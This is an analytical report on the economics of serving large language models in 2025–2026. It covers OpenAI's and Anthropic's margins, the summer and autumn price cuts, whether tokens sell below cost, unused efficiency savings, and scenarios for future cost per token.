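*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked audited accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. Those costs include research and staff, so the loss doesn't show whether serving was profitable. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had kept about 70% of its revenue in October after covering the computing costs of serving paying users, up from 52% at the end of 2024.

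| Company and period | Share of revenue left | After paying for | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | Cost of sales | Press report |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 82% | Serving compute | Outside estimate based on the filing |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 52% | All compute, including research | Company filing |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 42% | All compute, including research | Company filing |
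| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 52% | Compute for paying users | Press report |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | About 70% | Compute for paying users | Press report |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | About 50% | Serving that model | Outside guess (Epoch AI) |

The rows measure different things, so they shouldn't be joined into a single trend. OpenAI's 70% margin leaves out free users, who cost money to serve and bring in little revenue. Counting them could greatly lower the margin without changing the cost per token.

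The total of the estimates for Anthropic can be checked. The company spent $4.38 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, and the ratio for the fourth quarter implies another $3.0 billion, for a total of about $7.4 billion. Epoch AI's figures for serving and research, which relied on press reports, add up to $6.8 billion. The two totals are close enough to suggest that the press reports were roughly right about overall spending, but they don't confirm the split between serving and research.

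### The price cuts of summer and autumn 2026

Woolf lists the main changes between June and October. The table leaves out cache reads, some of which fell further.

| Date | Model | Old price (input / output) | New price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (for three months) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
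| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

The July and August cuts applied to models already on sale, so a smaller or better-designed model can't explain them. The September prices came with new models, which may need less computation per token.

The price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna is the hardest to explain. OpenAI attributed it to more efficient serving but quantified only two gains, the 20% cost cut from better kernels and the 15% efficiency gain from a better draft model. If both applied fully to Luna and their effects multiplied, the cost would fall to 0.8 ÷ 1.15, or about 70% of its earlier level. The price fell to 20% of its earlier level, which leaves a factor of 3.5 unexplained.

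Luna now costs 20 cents for every dollar it cost at launch. Its earlier profit margin could account for much of that cut, and the table shows what would have happened to each dollar of the launch price in that case.

| Gross margin at launch | Serving cost at launch | Cost after the two gains | Result at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.70 | Loss, unless other gains cut the cost by 71% |
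| 50% | $0.50 | $0.35 | Loss, unless other gains cut the cost by 43% |
| 71% | $0.29 | $0.20 | Break-even |
| 80% | $0.20 | $0.14 | Gross margin of 30% |

A launch margin of 71% is close to the margin The Information reported for OpenAI's paying users in October 2025. That figure was a company-wide average, and nobody has published a margin for Luna.

Better load balancing and server settings, for which OpenAI gave no figures, may account for part of the gap, but a factor of 3.5 would be very large. The public software for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200 improved by a factor of 1.7 in its first six weeks, which was already fast. The Luna cut came only three weeks after the model's introduction, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*.

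The prices of the other GPT-5.6 models also make a purely technical explanation unlikely. On the day OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, it cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and left the price of Sol, the largest, unchanged. Improvements in kernels and load balancing would probably have made all three cheaper to serve to some degree. If cost had been the main consideration, it is hard to see why Sol's customers saw no benefit until three weeks later.

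Competition explains the pattern better, since Luna had more cheap rivals than Sol. DeepSeek had sold V4 Flash since April for 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. At launch, Luna cost 7 times as much for input and 21 times as much for output, and the cut lowered those ratios to 1.4 and 4.3. Woolf points to a chart in OpenAI's own announcement in which Luna, at its old price, would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

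Customers were also objecting. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in early June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

A lower price can later reduce the cost per token by attracting enough traffic to fill larger batches. Sacra reports that Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in the week ending August 18. But OpenAI already ran one of the largest services, so extra traffic would reduce its cost per token only slightly, unless Luna had been lightly used before.

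So OpenAI most likely gave up a large margin while serving also became moderately cheaper. Counting the whole 80% as an efficiency gain would probably overstate that gain several times over.

Anthropic's price cut for Opus is more likely to reflect a lower cost. According to the announcement of Opus 5.5, quoted by Woolf, the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5, and its pricing reflects that". Anthropic didn't say how much less. Input and output prices fell by 20%, and the cache-read price fell by 60%. For a coding agent with the token mix that Zhu and colleagues found in *TraceLab*, the bill would fall by about 44%, near the low end of Woolf's estimate of 40–60%. Because Opus 5.5 is a new model, the cut is evidence that better models lower costs, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have served Opus 5 more cheaply.

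The cuts had little effect on Anthropic's third-quarter accounts. The $600 million is 3.4% of what revenue would have been without them, partly because Opus 5.5 went on sale eight days before the quarter ended. Most of the model's effect will come in the fourth quarter.

### Are companies selling tokens below cost?

Some investors argue that today's prices can't last because they don't cover the cost of serving. In May 2026, *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, called price increases on the strongest models inevitable. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) claims that the lowest prices are below serving cost and that private credit covers the difference.

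People on the two sides of this dispute often mean different things by cost. It can mean the extra cost of one more request, the average cost of serving, or the cost of everything the company does, including research. A token can sell for more than the average cost of serving it while the company as a whole loses billions, as OpenAI did in 2025.

#### Average prices at the large companies

Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence that its average token sells for more than it costs to serve. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was more than twice its total compute spending. Even if all of that compute had gone to serving customers and none to research, the average token would have sold for about twice its compute cost. Payments to cloud partners don't change this conclusion, because Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million after all operating expenses.

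Its loss of $567 million in the third quarter doesn't reverse the result either. Revenue still exceeded the cost of all compute by 72%, and the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute spending, part of it for research. A company with idle chips under contract can profitably sell an extra token for almost nothing, but one that has to rent expensive short-term capacity to serve that token may lose money on it, even if its average margin is high.

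The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. The reported 70% margin would mean that it priced its paid tokens well above the cost of serving them, but that figure dates from before the 2026 price cuts. No public evidence shows whether Luna's price still covers its costs.

#### The lowest prices

PitchBook's best example is xAI. It calls xAI's Grok 4.5 the best value on paper, but the business segment that includes the model is losing more than $6 billion a year. That loss presumably includes training, so it doesn't show that each token sells for less than it costs to serve.

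DeepSeek's published cost figures suggest that its price for V4 Flash, one of the lowest well-known prices, is above serving cost. In February 2025, on rented H800s, decode cost the company about 30 cents per million tokens and prefill about 14 cents per million uncached tokens. V4 Flash has about a third as many active weights as the models DeepSeek served then. If cost fell in proportion, decode would cost about 11 cents per million tokens and prefill about 5, while DeepSeek charged 28 and 14 cents, respectively. This estimate is rough, and idle hours would raise the cost. A rival with a larger model or less busy chips could still lose money by matching DeepSeek's price.

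The prices charged by independent hosts of open-weight models are also evidence of what serving costs. These hosts don't pay for training, so most of their costs are for serving, and they can't make up a loss on tokens by selling a chatbot of their own. Based on the estimates of Patel and colleagues, the cloud company Crusoe would keep 41% of its revenue from DeepSeek R1 even if its chips were busy only half the time. This assumes that customers buy eight input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, nine million tokens bring in $16.20 and cost $4.80 to serve with busy chips, or $9.60 with chips that are busy half the time. In the half-busy case, Crusoe would lose money on the output tokens but more than make up the loss on the input tokens.

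Hosts of large open models can more easily lose money by running batches that are too small. American hosts such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3, according to Sacra. By the earlier calculation, reading its weights costs $2.66 per million output tokens in a batch of 64 requests, which together use about two-thirds of the experts. A batch of about 4,200 uses all the experts but spreads the reading over far more tokens, so the cost falls to about 6 cents, before counting caches and communication. At the same price, one host could therefore make a profit while another loses money. Hosts also raise money from investors and can sell at a loss for a while, so a price is good evidence of cost only if it lasts.

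UncoverAlpha's forecast has mostly been wrong so far. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had lowered prices on most of their main models. The forecast was partly right about the top of the market, where Claude Fable 5 sold for twice the price of Opus 5.

#### Subscriptions and free use

A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so revenue per token depends on how many tokens that person uses. Sacra reports that subscriptions brought Anthropic $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue, while metered use brought in $26.3 billion.

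A company loses money on a $200 monthly plan only if serving the subscriber costs more than $200. People who argue that such plans are subsidized usually compare the subscriber's use with metered prices instead. At Opus 5.5's metered prices, a coding request with the median token counts in *TraceLab* costs about 3.2 cents, so $200 would buy around 6,000 such requests. Somebody running several agents all day can exceed that. But if serving costs a fifth of the metered price, the plan breaks even at $1,000 of metered use, or about 31,000 requests.

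Subscriptions as a whole probably covered the cost of their computing in the first half of 2026. If they made up 21% of revenue then too, they brought in about $3.4 billion, which is more than Downing's estimate for all serving compute, including the part subscribers didn't use. If that estimate is too low and serving took nearly half of the compute bill, subscriptions could have lost money.

Usage limits also protect the company from its heaviest users. UncoverAlpha cites complaints from Claude Code users in March 2026 that they had used up a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes, and takes the complaints as a sign that Anthropic couldn't afford the demand. A shortage of chips would produce the same complaints even if every plan were profitable. The March 26 Claude Code bug may also have caused some of them.

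Free use brings in no direct revenue. This matters most to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI has begun testing ads in its free and cheapest versions. Until ad revenue covers the computing cost of free use, paying customers or investors have to fund it, whatever margin OpenAI earns on the tokens it sells.

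## Do growth-first companies leave large savings unused?

In 2026, Anthropic sold its average token for well above what it cost to serve, and a company with margins like that can afford a good deal of waste. The growth-first argument holds that fast-growing AI companies really are wasteful, for an understandable reason. It has four steps:

1. A fast-growing company is short of strong engineers and chips, and new models and new users get first claim on both.
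2. Lowering the cost of serving takes the same engineers.
3. Large savings therefore remain on the models and chips the company already has.
4. If growth slowed, the company could move its engineers to serving and make those savings quickly.

The industry's pricing is consistent with a growth-first strategy. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* compares AI companies' low prices with those Amazon and Uber used to win customers. But a company that keeps prices low can still try to cut its costs. If serving takes 90 cents of each dollar of revenue, cutting that cost by 10% raises what is left from 10 cents to 19.

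### Three meanings of "unused"

A company may know of a cost-saving method and not apply it, or it may not have discovered the method yet. It may also hold spare capacity so that answers arrive quickly and the service keeps running through a failure or a surge in demand.

Only known methods are strictly unused savings, because the operator could apply them now to its existing model and chips. A slowdown would bring savings from undiscovered methods only if the extra engineers found some. Giving up deliberate spare capacity would save money immediately but worsen service for customers.

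Customers pay a lot for speed. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same open-weight models, looking for the cheapest provider with good answers for each model and task. Requiring a response within ten seconds raised the cost by 19%. A one-second limit multiplied the cost by 2.62, and no provider could meet that limit for half of the model-task combinations. An operator that runs small batches to meet such a limit may look inefficient to an outsider who sees only how busy the chips are.

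### The report that OpenAI halved its costs

In June 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues about newly discovered optimizations that would more than halve the cost of inference. The engineers applied them to ChatGPT for visitors without an account. At one point, the number of Nvidia GPUs needed to serve those visitors fell to "just a couple hundred".

The story relies on one person with knowledge of the discussions and doesn't identify the techniques. It mentions quantisation, caching, batching and routing as possibilities, all of which were well known by then. OpenAI may have discovered something new or applied known methods more thoroughly.

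A few hundred chips may be about what any well-run service of that size would need. At the rate DeepSeek's service achieved in February 2025, 200 chips could generate 18.5 billion tokens a day, enough for 37 million answers of 500 tokens each. The Information adds that OpenAI probably gets little traffic from these visitors, because it limits what they can do.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that nobody outside the company knows how many chips guest traffic needed before, and it leaves open whether the gains would carry over to the full product, which has far more features. At $2 an hour each, 200 chips cost $9,600 a day, so halving the cost of guest traffic matters to OpenAI mainly as a trial for the rest of its service.

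OpenAI's public account from July is better evidence, although it too comes from the company. Better kernels and a better draft model would together lower the cost by about 30% if both gains applied in full. This work may partly overlap with what The Information described.

Both accounts support the claim that large savings remained in mid-2026, even at a company that had been serving models to the public for years. They also weaken the growth-first explanation, since OpenAI put people on the problem and found these savings while it was growing fast.

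### Rough settings and short-lived models

Tuning server settings is the clearest case of a known method going unused for lack of labor. OpenAI relied on rules of thumb for these settings until it used GPT-5.6 Sol to tune them. If AI agents can do more of this work, a shortage of engineers will explain less of the waste.

Companies also replace models before they have finished tuning them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on April 16. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eleven weeks after GPT-5.5.

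Public software gives some idea of how much tuning a new model needs. Shan and colleagues write that DeepSeek V4 needed thousands of engineering hours. On Nvidia's B300, a kernel that handles all the experts at once and a change in the number of chips that share them tripled throughput in less than a week. Much of the improvement on the GB300 came from rearranging the work. The first setup mostly spread the experts over 8 chips and had one or two groups of prefill chips for each decode group. A later one used 16 chips and four to twelve prefill groups. PyTorch describes another gap in the early software, which stored the experts' weights in 4 bits but kept the activations in 8 until a later update. Most of these methods were already known, but engineers still had to adapt them to the new model.

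A simple calculation shows how the cost of this delay depends on how long a model stays in service. If the extra cost of an untuned model falls steadily to zero over the tuning period, then

**average extra cost = extra cost at launch × weeks of tuning ÷ (2 × weeks in service)**

On the B200, software improvements raised V4 Pro's throughput by a factor of 1.7 in six weeks, so each token cost 70% more at launch than it did six weeks later. A model that stays in service for eleven weeks would cost 19% more on average than if it had been fully tuned from the start, so 16% of its total bill would be waste. Over a year in service, the waste would be only 4% of the bill.

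The 16% is probably too high for OpenAI or Anthropic. They can tune a model for months before releasing it, while the developers of public software often first see the weights on release day. A new model with the same design as its predecessor can also reuse most of the old kernels. On the other hand, tuning may keep producing gains after six weeks.

Further savings do get harder to find. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a method that sends the shared expert's work to less busy chips. It raised throughput by only 1.5–4.7% on DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which engineers had been tuning for more than a year. Other methods may still do more, but gains of a few percent at a time seem reasonable to expect for a mature model.

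### Whether serving and research need the same people

Some of the people who could make serving cheaper also work on new models. OpenAI's job advertisement *TL, Research Inference* is for someone to turn new model designs into fast serving systems and influence how researchers design the next ones. Another OpenAI advertisement, for an engineer to work on the video model Sora, lists helping researchers develop "inference-friendly models" as part of the job. According to the advertisement, the new engineer will also let the team's leaders concentrate on "higher-leverage initiatives", which suggests that the leaders had been spending time on serving and wanted to spend less.

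This overlap also gives a growth-first company a reason to improve its serving, even if it cares only about its next model, because researchers run models too. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Inference* lists two purposes for the team, serving customers and speeding up research. Writing trial answers took over 70% of the time in the reinforcement-learning runs that Gao and colleagues measured. Software that wrote them twice as fast would shorten such a run by about 35%.

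Some savings do little for research or the next model, such as those from merging underused deployments, retiring old versions and tuning a model that will be retired in a few months. The argument that growth-first companies leave savings unused is more convincing for these than for kernels or speculative decoding.

### What a chip is worth when customers are waiting

The main objection to the argument is that growth itself gives companies a reason to be efficient. A company that is turning customers away can use each freed chip to serve another paying customer, whereas a company with spare chips saves only the running costs of the chips it no longer needs.

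AI companies were short of computing power for much of 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic was metering tokens during those hours on weekdays. OpenAI had set new daily limits for Plus subscribers and dropped Sora, partly to free computing power. In July, OpenAI still described the world as "compute-constrained", and at the end of September Albergotti (2026) treated computing power as the company's bottleneck in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens at current prices is growing roughly tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, but calls the estimate highly uncertain.

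Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying users on the day it announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It also stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for its Pro and Max plans. Chips freed by better software could also have allowed these changes, without a new data center.

This makes it hard to believe that a growing company would knowingly ignore a large and easy saving. But the cost per token may not fall, because the company could use the freed capacity for longer reasoning or faster answers, as in OpenAI's Fast mode.

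### A worked example of the incentive

Suppose a company spends $10 million a day on serving. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 208,000 chips, slightly fewer than Colossus 1 holds. The amount is realistic, since the outside estimate based on Anthropic's prospectus implies at most $16 million a day in the first half of 2026.

A 10% saving is worth $1 million a day and frees about 21,000 chips. In March 2026, OpenAI's advertisement for the research inference job listed base pay of $380,000 to $555,000. Twenty engineers at the top of that range cost $11 million a year, or perhaps $22 million with shares and benefits, so about three weeks of the saving would cover the team's annual cost. A company of this size would therefore not skip the work to save on salaries.

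It might still leave the work undone because those engineers could do something more valuable. Anthropic's average daily revenue rose from about $52 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $127 million in the second, which means daily revenue grew by an average of more than $800,000 each day. If twenty engineers could bring that growth forward by a week, revenue would be almost $6 million a day higher for as long as growth continued at that pace. Even if only half of that were profit, it would exceed a saving of $1 million.

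This is the best case for the growth-first strategy, and it would make leaving the savings unused a sensible choice. It depends on whether twenty serving specialists can bring a new model forward by a week. It also assumes that the company has enough chips to serve the new users, which was often untrue in 2026.

The risk of faults is the other limit. Suppose the company has revenue of $40 million a day, and each change to its serving system has a 5% chance of causing a fault that reduces revenue by 2% for a year. The expected loss is $40,000 a day per change. A single change that saves $1 million a day is clearly worth that risk.

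But savings often come in small pieces. If the company needs twenty changes that each save 0.5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them causes a fault, and the expected loss is $800,000 a day, which cancels most of the saving. The company can lower the risk by testing each change, but testing takes up the same engineers' time.

Such faults occur even in software from the chips' maker. Shan and colleagues describe how Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM at first gave an error instead of running DeepSeek V4 Pro, because one kernel handled only vectors of 4,096 numbers and the model uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced the error but did not change the kernel. For more than a week, the software on its default settings ran without crashing immediately, but it corrupted the model's calculations and gave invalid answers.

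After its own problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that could make Claude less intelligent. In the example, delaying a 10% saving by two weeks would cost $14 million. A careful company will therefore always have some known savings that it hasn't made yet.

### DeepSeek as an imperfect comparison

US export controls restrict which chips DeepSeek can get, so it looks like a natural test of what a company does when it can't simply buy more. It has put unusual effort into efficiency, as its small KV caches and detailed account of its serving system show. According to The Decoder, it also released an open-source method in June 2026 that speeds up requests by 60–85%. If throughput per chip rose by as much, the cost per token would fall by 38–46%, but a faster answer for one user doesn't always mean more tokens per chip.

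The comparison is a poor measure of the savings American companies leave unused. Much of DeepSeek's advantage comes from the design of its models, which another company can't copy without training a new model. DeepSeek also kept its costs down in 2025 by serving answers slowly. Shan and colleagues add that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips, a constraint its American rivals don't have.

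DeepSeek's chip shortage also didn't lead it to find every saving. Within about two months of DeepSeek's account, LMSYS was getting more output per machine from the same model than DeepSeek had reported, though in an easier test. American companies were short of chips too, so comparing them with DeepSeek mainly shows the effect of different kinds of shortage.

DeepSeek's example shows how quickly a published method can spread. *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang*, ucalyptus's summary of the LMSYS post, reports that the LMSYS setup, which used the same main ideas as DeepSeek's, produced up to five times as many output tokens as the ordinary way of splitting the model across the same chips. Slides by SGLang (2025), the project whose software LMSYS used, list more than ten other teams that reproduced the result. A large company with its own serving engineers is unlikely to have missed such a large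 saving when so many outside teams could copy it.

### What would happen if growth slowed

A slowdown would help with some of these problems. If a company released new models less often, each model would spend more of its life fully tuned, even with the same engineering effort. Engineers would also have more time to work on old deployments and run slow, careful tests.

Spending would take longer to fall. Anthropic's five-year leases with Broadcom alone cost about $32 billion a year. If the company needed 30% fewer chips for the same traffic and had no new customers to serve with the spare ones, it would still owe rent on them. It could use the spare chips for research or rent them out, but other AI companies would probably have spare chips at the same time, and rental prices would fall. Weaker demand could also leave batches emptier, which raises the cost per token.

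So the last step of the growth-first argument is only partly right. After a slowdown, a company could probably reduce the chip time per token fairly quickly, but its bill would fall only as contracts ended. It would also have less reason to hurry, because no customers would be waiting for the freed chips.

### Evidence that would decide the question

The best test would compare what different operators spend to serve the same open-weight model on the same chips, at the same speed and with the same number format. As a public reference point, Shan and colleagues report that in June 2026 a GB300 rack could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens per second per user for 15.6 cents per million output tokens, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same test with its own software. A much higher cost would show that the company was not using methods available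 to everyone, while a much lower one would mean that public benchmarks make the big companies' remaining savings look larger than they are.

Comparing providers' prices can't replace such a test. In a study by He and colleagues, providers' prices for the same model differed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 for four of the six models. The largest factor was 8.8, for one small Llama model. Providers with higher prices also tended to be faster in all 21 combinations of model and test that the researchers measured at full scale.

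Providers of the same model can differ in the quality of their answers, and a provider that saves money by lowering quality hasn't found an unused saving. On one mathematics test, accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 40% to 75% across eleven providers. One deployment of that model did nearly as well as the others on factual questions but failed badly at problems that need several steps of reasoning.

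Similar prices also do not show that hosts are equally efficient. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that list prices for popular open models cluster while speeds vary widely. An efficient host and a wasteful one may charge the same because they match each other's prices.

A company could also publish its throughput in production as a share of the theoretical ceiling. Public software on the H200 reached about 20% of that ceiling in the earlier calculation for DeepSeek R1. The figure would be useful only if the company also published the speed it promises users and the hours its hardware is in use, because otherwise readers couldn't distinguish poor software from capacity kept spare on purpose. Changes in the figure over time may be more informative than its level. SemiAnalysis already charts the throughput of public software at a fixed speed per user, and a large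 company could add its own line to the chart.

If the growth-first argument is right, the cost of serving an unchanged model on unchanged chips should fall faster after growth slows, as engineers become available. It should fall more slowly if the shortage of chips drives efficiency. Average cost per token is not a suitable measure for this test, because it also changes with new models, new chips and the mix of customers.

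Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 doesn't show whether growth-first companies leave large savings unused. Its revenue growth slowed from 147% to 47% in a quarter, which is still extremely fast, and the high cost of short-term chips obscured any efficiency gains its engineers made.

### How much is probably left

The table gives rough estimates of savings for a large AI company in late 2026. It covers known methods applied to current models and chips, with speed and reliability unchanged for users. Each percentage is a share of the serving bill, and the last row multiplies the shares that remain after each saving.

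| Source of savings | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning new models sooner | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Better kernels, draft models, settings and load balancing | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Merging deployments and retiring old versions | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| All three together | 10% | 27% | 50% |

The figures for new models come from the calculation of how long a model stays in service. For kernels and settings, the low figure resembles what LMSYS gained on a model that engineers had long been tuning, and the high one assumes another round of gains as big as OpenAI's in July. The figures for merging and retiring are guesses. They allow for the possibility that a company with dozens of separate pools saves a good part of the quarter estimated earlier for Google.

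A saving of 10–50% would let the same chips serve between 1.1 and 2 times as many tokens. For a company that spends $10 million a day, a 30% saving would be worth about $1 billion a year, which is a large sum but far less than a tenfold reduction in cost would save.

The estimate could be too high. The first two rows overlap, because tuning a new model consists largely of writing kernels and choosing settings. OpenAI chose which gains to publish, and it has already made them, so its next gains may well be smaller. Some of the apparent waste in separate pools may have good reasons, such as customers' rules about where their data can go.

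It could also be too low. If software could reach 50% of the theoretical ceiling, where public software now reaches 20%, the cost would fall by 60%. Nobody has shown how to do that for a large mixture of experts at ordinary speeds, so closing most of that gap would take methods that haven't been discovered. If the halving that The Information reported at OpenAI works for all of ChatGPT, competitors may have a similar saving available, while OpenAI has less left to find.

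## Forecasting the cost per token and total spending

The 10–50% that a large company could still save applies only to its present models and chips. Over two years, the same company will also buy new chips, replace its models and adopt methods nobody has discovered yet. A forecaster can combine all this in six steps:

1. Decide what stays fixed, the model or the capability.
2. Choose a unit, the token or the finished task.
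3. List the levers that are still open, leaving out savings the operator has already made.
4. Remove the overlaps between them.
5. Combine what is left.
6. Check the result against the limits of the hardware.

Fixing the model leaves out everything gained by switching to a smaller model that does the same work, which accounts for much of the past fall in prices. That choice suits an operator planning next year's chip budget for a model it already runs. A customer who wants to know when a task becomes affordable should fix the capability instead, and should count finished tasks:

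**cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × cost per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed**

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 40% of the time, a finished task costs 25 cents on average. A stronger model that costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time finishes the task for about 22 cents. This calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. A model that fails a hard task once will often fail it again, so the weaker model's average cost is probably higher than 25 cents.

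### Why quoted gains don't multiply

Suppose decode makes up 60 cents of each dollar of serving cost and prefill the other 40. A method that doubles decode speed cuts the 60 cents to 30, so the total falls by only 30%, to 70 cents. If better caching also halves the prefill work, the total drops to 50 cents.

Multiplying the two headline gains would have given 25 cents. Multiplying the shares of the bill that remain after each one (70% and 80%) gives 56 cents, which is too high because savings on separate parts of a bill should be added. It is safer to multiply the gains within decode and within prefill, then add the two resulting costs.

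Even within decode, two methods may use the same idle arithmetic capacity. In the earlier example with 70 billion weights, the large batch on eight chips cut the cost from 44 cents per million tokens to 6.1, and speculative decoding with four drafted tokens made the small batch 2.4 times as fast. Multiplying the gains gives a predicted cost of 2.5 cents, but using both methods costs 6.6 cents.

Gains can also overlap because one figure already includes another. For example, most of the B200's 3.65-fold advantage over the H200 on GLM-5 came from running the model in 4 bits. A forecaster who uses 3.65 as the gain from the new chip, then applies a separate gain for 4-bit numbers, counts the 4-bit saving twice.

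### Setting a floor

Better code can lower the cost per token only until throughput reaches its theoretical ceiling. Public software for DeepSeek R1 on eight H200s reached 20% of that ceiling at peak throughput, so better code could make those tokens at most five times cheaper. At 50 tokens per second per user, it reached 14%, so tokens served at that speed could become about seven times cheaper. A forecast of larger savings has to assume a change that raises the ceiling, such as fewer bits per weight, speculative decoding, a different model or a newer chip.

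The savings from cheaper hardware are also limited. Electricity was about 7% of the annual cost in Epoch AI's data center model, so if chips and buildings were free but used as much power as before, a token would still cost about 7% of what it does now.

### Three scenarios for the next two years

The table shows how one dollar of serving cost changes from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. The upper rows are assumptions consistent with the measurements in earlier sections, and the lower rows follow from them. Speed per user and the hours chips are in use stay the same.

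| | Growth and new chips continue | Chip supply stalls, software improves | Model development pauses, engineers turn to serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off saving from known methods, in the first year | 15% | 27% | 40% |
| Continuing software gain per year | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3, then 1.1 |
| Hardware cost per unit of work, each year | Falls by a factor of 1.5 | Rises by 20% | Unchanged |
| Gain from better models per year | 2 | 1.5 | None |
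| **Same model, after one year** | $0.47 | $0.67 | $0.46 |
| **Same model, after two years** | $0.26 | $0.62 | $0.42 |
| **Same capability, after two years** | $0.07 | $0.28 | $0.42 |

In the growth scenario, the company postpones many known savings, but new chips more than make up for it. The scenario assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is above the long-run trend of about 1.3. The assumed gain is still far below the jump from one rack generation to the next, because an operator replaces only some of its chips each year.

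The second scenario depends heavily on GPU rents. Demand already exceeds supply. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that GPU rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48% over the past year, and that one such company, CoreWeave, charges 30–50% more when leases renew. In another post, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who expects capacity to fall short of demand in 2027 as well. If rents rose 48% a year instead of 20%, serving the same model would cost 95 cents after two years, even with the software improvements. An operator whose long contract fixed its rent would pay 43 cents.

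In the third scenario, the cost falls by more than half in the first year and by only 9% in the second. Most of the early drop is a one-off saving, since a company can merge its half-empty deployments or retire an old model only once. Extrapolating the first year's rate of decline would give 21 cents at the end of the second year, half the scenario's figure. The first year's costs are also almost the same with growth as with a pause, so they would do little to show which scenario had come true.

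The pause scenario is probably too optimistic about serving. It includes a total software gain of 2.4 times. If all of that gain came from faster code, a large mixture-of-experts model that starts at 20% of the ceiling would reach 48%, and real systems have reached levels like that only with simpler models. However, some of the gain would come from merging deployments, which doesn't require faster code.

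For customers, the growth scenario is by far the best of the three, although it is the one in which operators save the least on their existing models. A task that today's models can do would cost 7 cents on the dollar, compared with 42 cents if model development paused. The 7-cent figure depends mostly on the assumed twofold annual gain from better models, which is also the least certain number in the table. With a 1.5-fold annual gain, the cost would be 12 cents.

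### Why spending can rise as tokens get cheaper

A customer's bill depends on two other quantities besides price:

**total spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × average price per token**

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. In the growth scenario, the cost per token of an unchanged model falls by a factor of 3.8. If the operator passed on the whole saving, a customer who replaced a chatbot with an agent would still pay 1.3 to 7.9 times as much per task. The customer's total spending would rise further if they used the agent for more tasks or chose a more expensive model.

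All of these changes show up in data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from applications to many models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), the number of tokens rose 59% in July 2026, the average price per token fell 13.6%, and spending rose 37%. These figures are consistent, since 1.59 × 0.864 ≈ 1.37.

The whole decline in average price, however, came from customers sending more of their work to cheap models, so it doesn't measure changes in the cost of serving. Vercel calculates that with June's mix of models, the average price would have stayed about the same. OpenAI's average price, for example, fell 42% because 85% of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Vercel also values every request at list price, which leaves out any discounts.

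Tasks were getting longer at the same time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, used about 12 times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5. Most of the spending also went to expensive models. Anthropic processed 30% of the tokens but received 65% of the spending, because its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as other companies' tokens.

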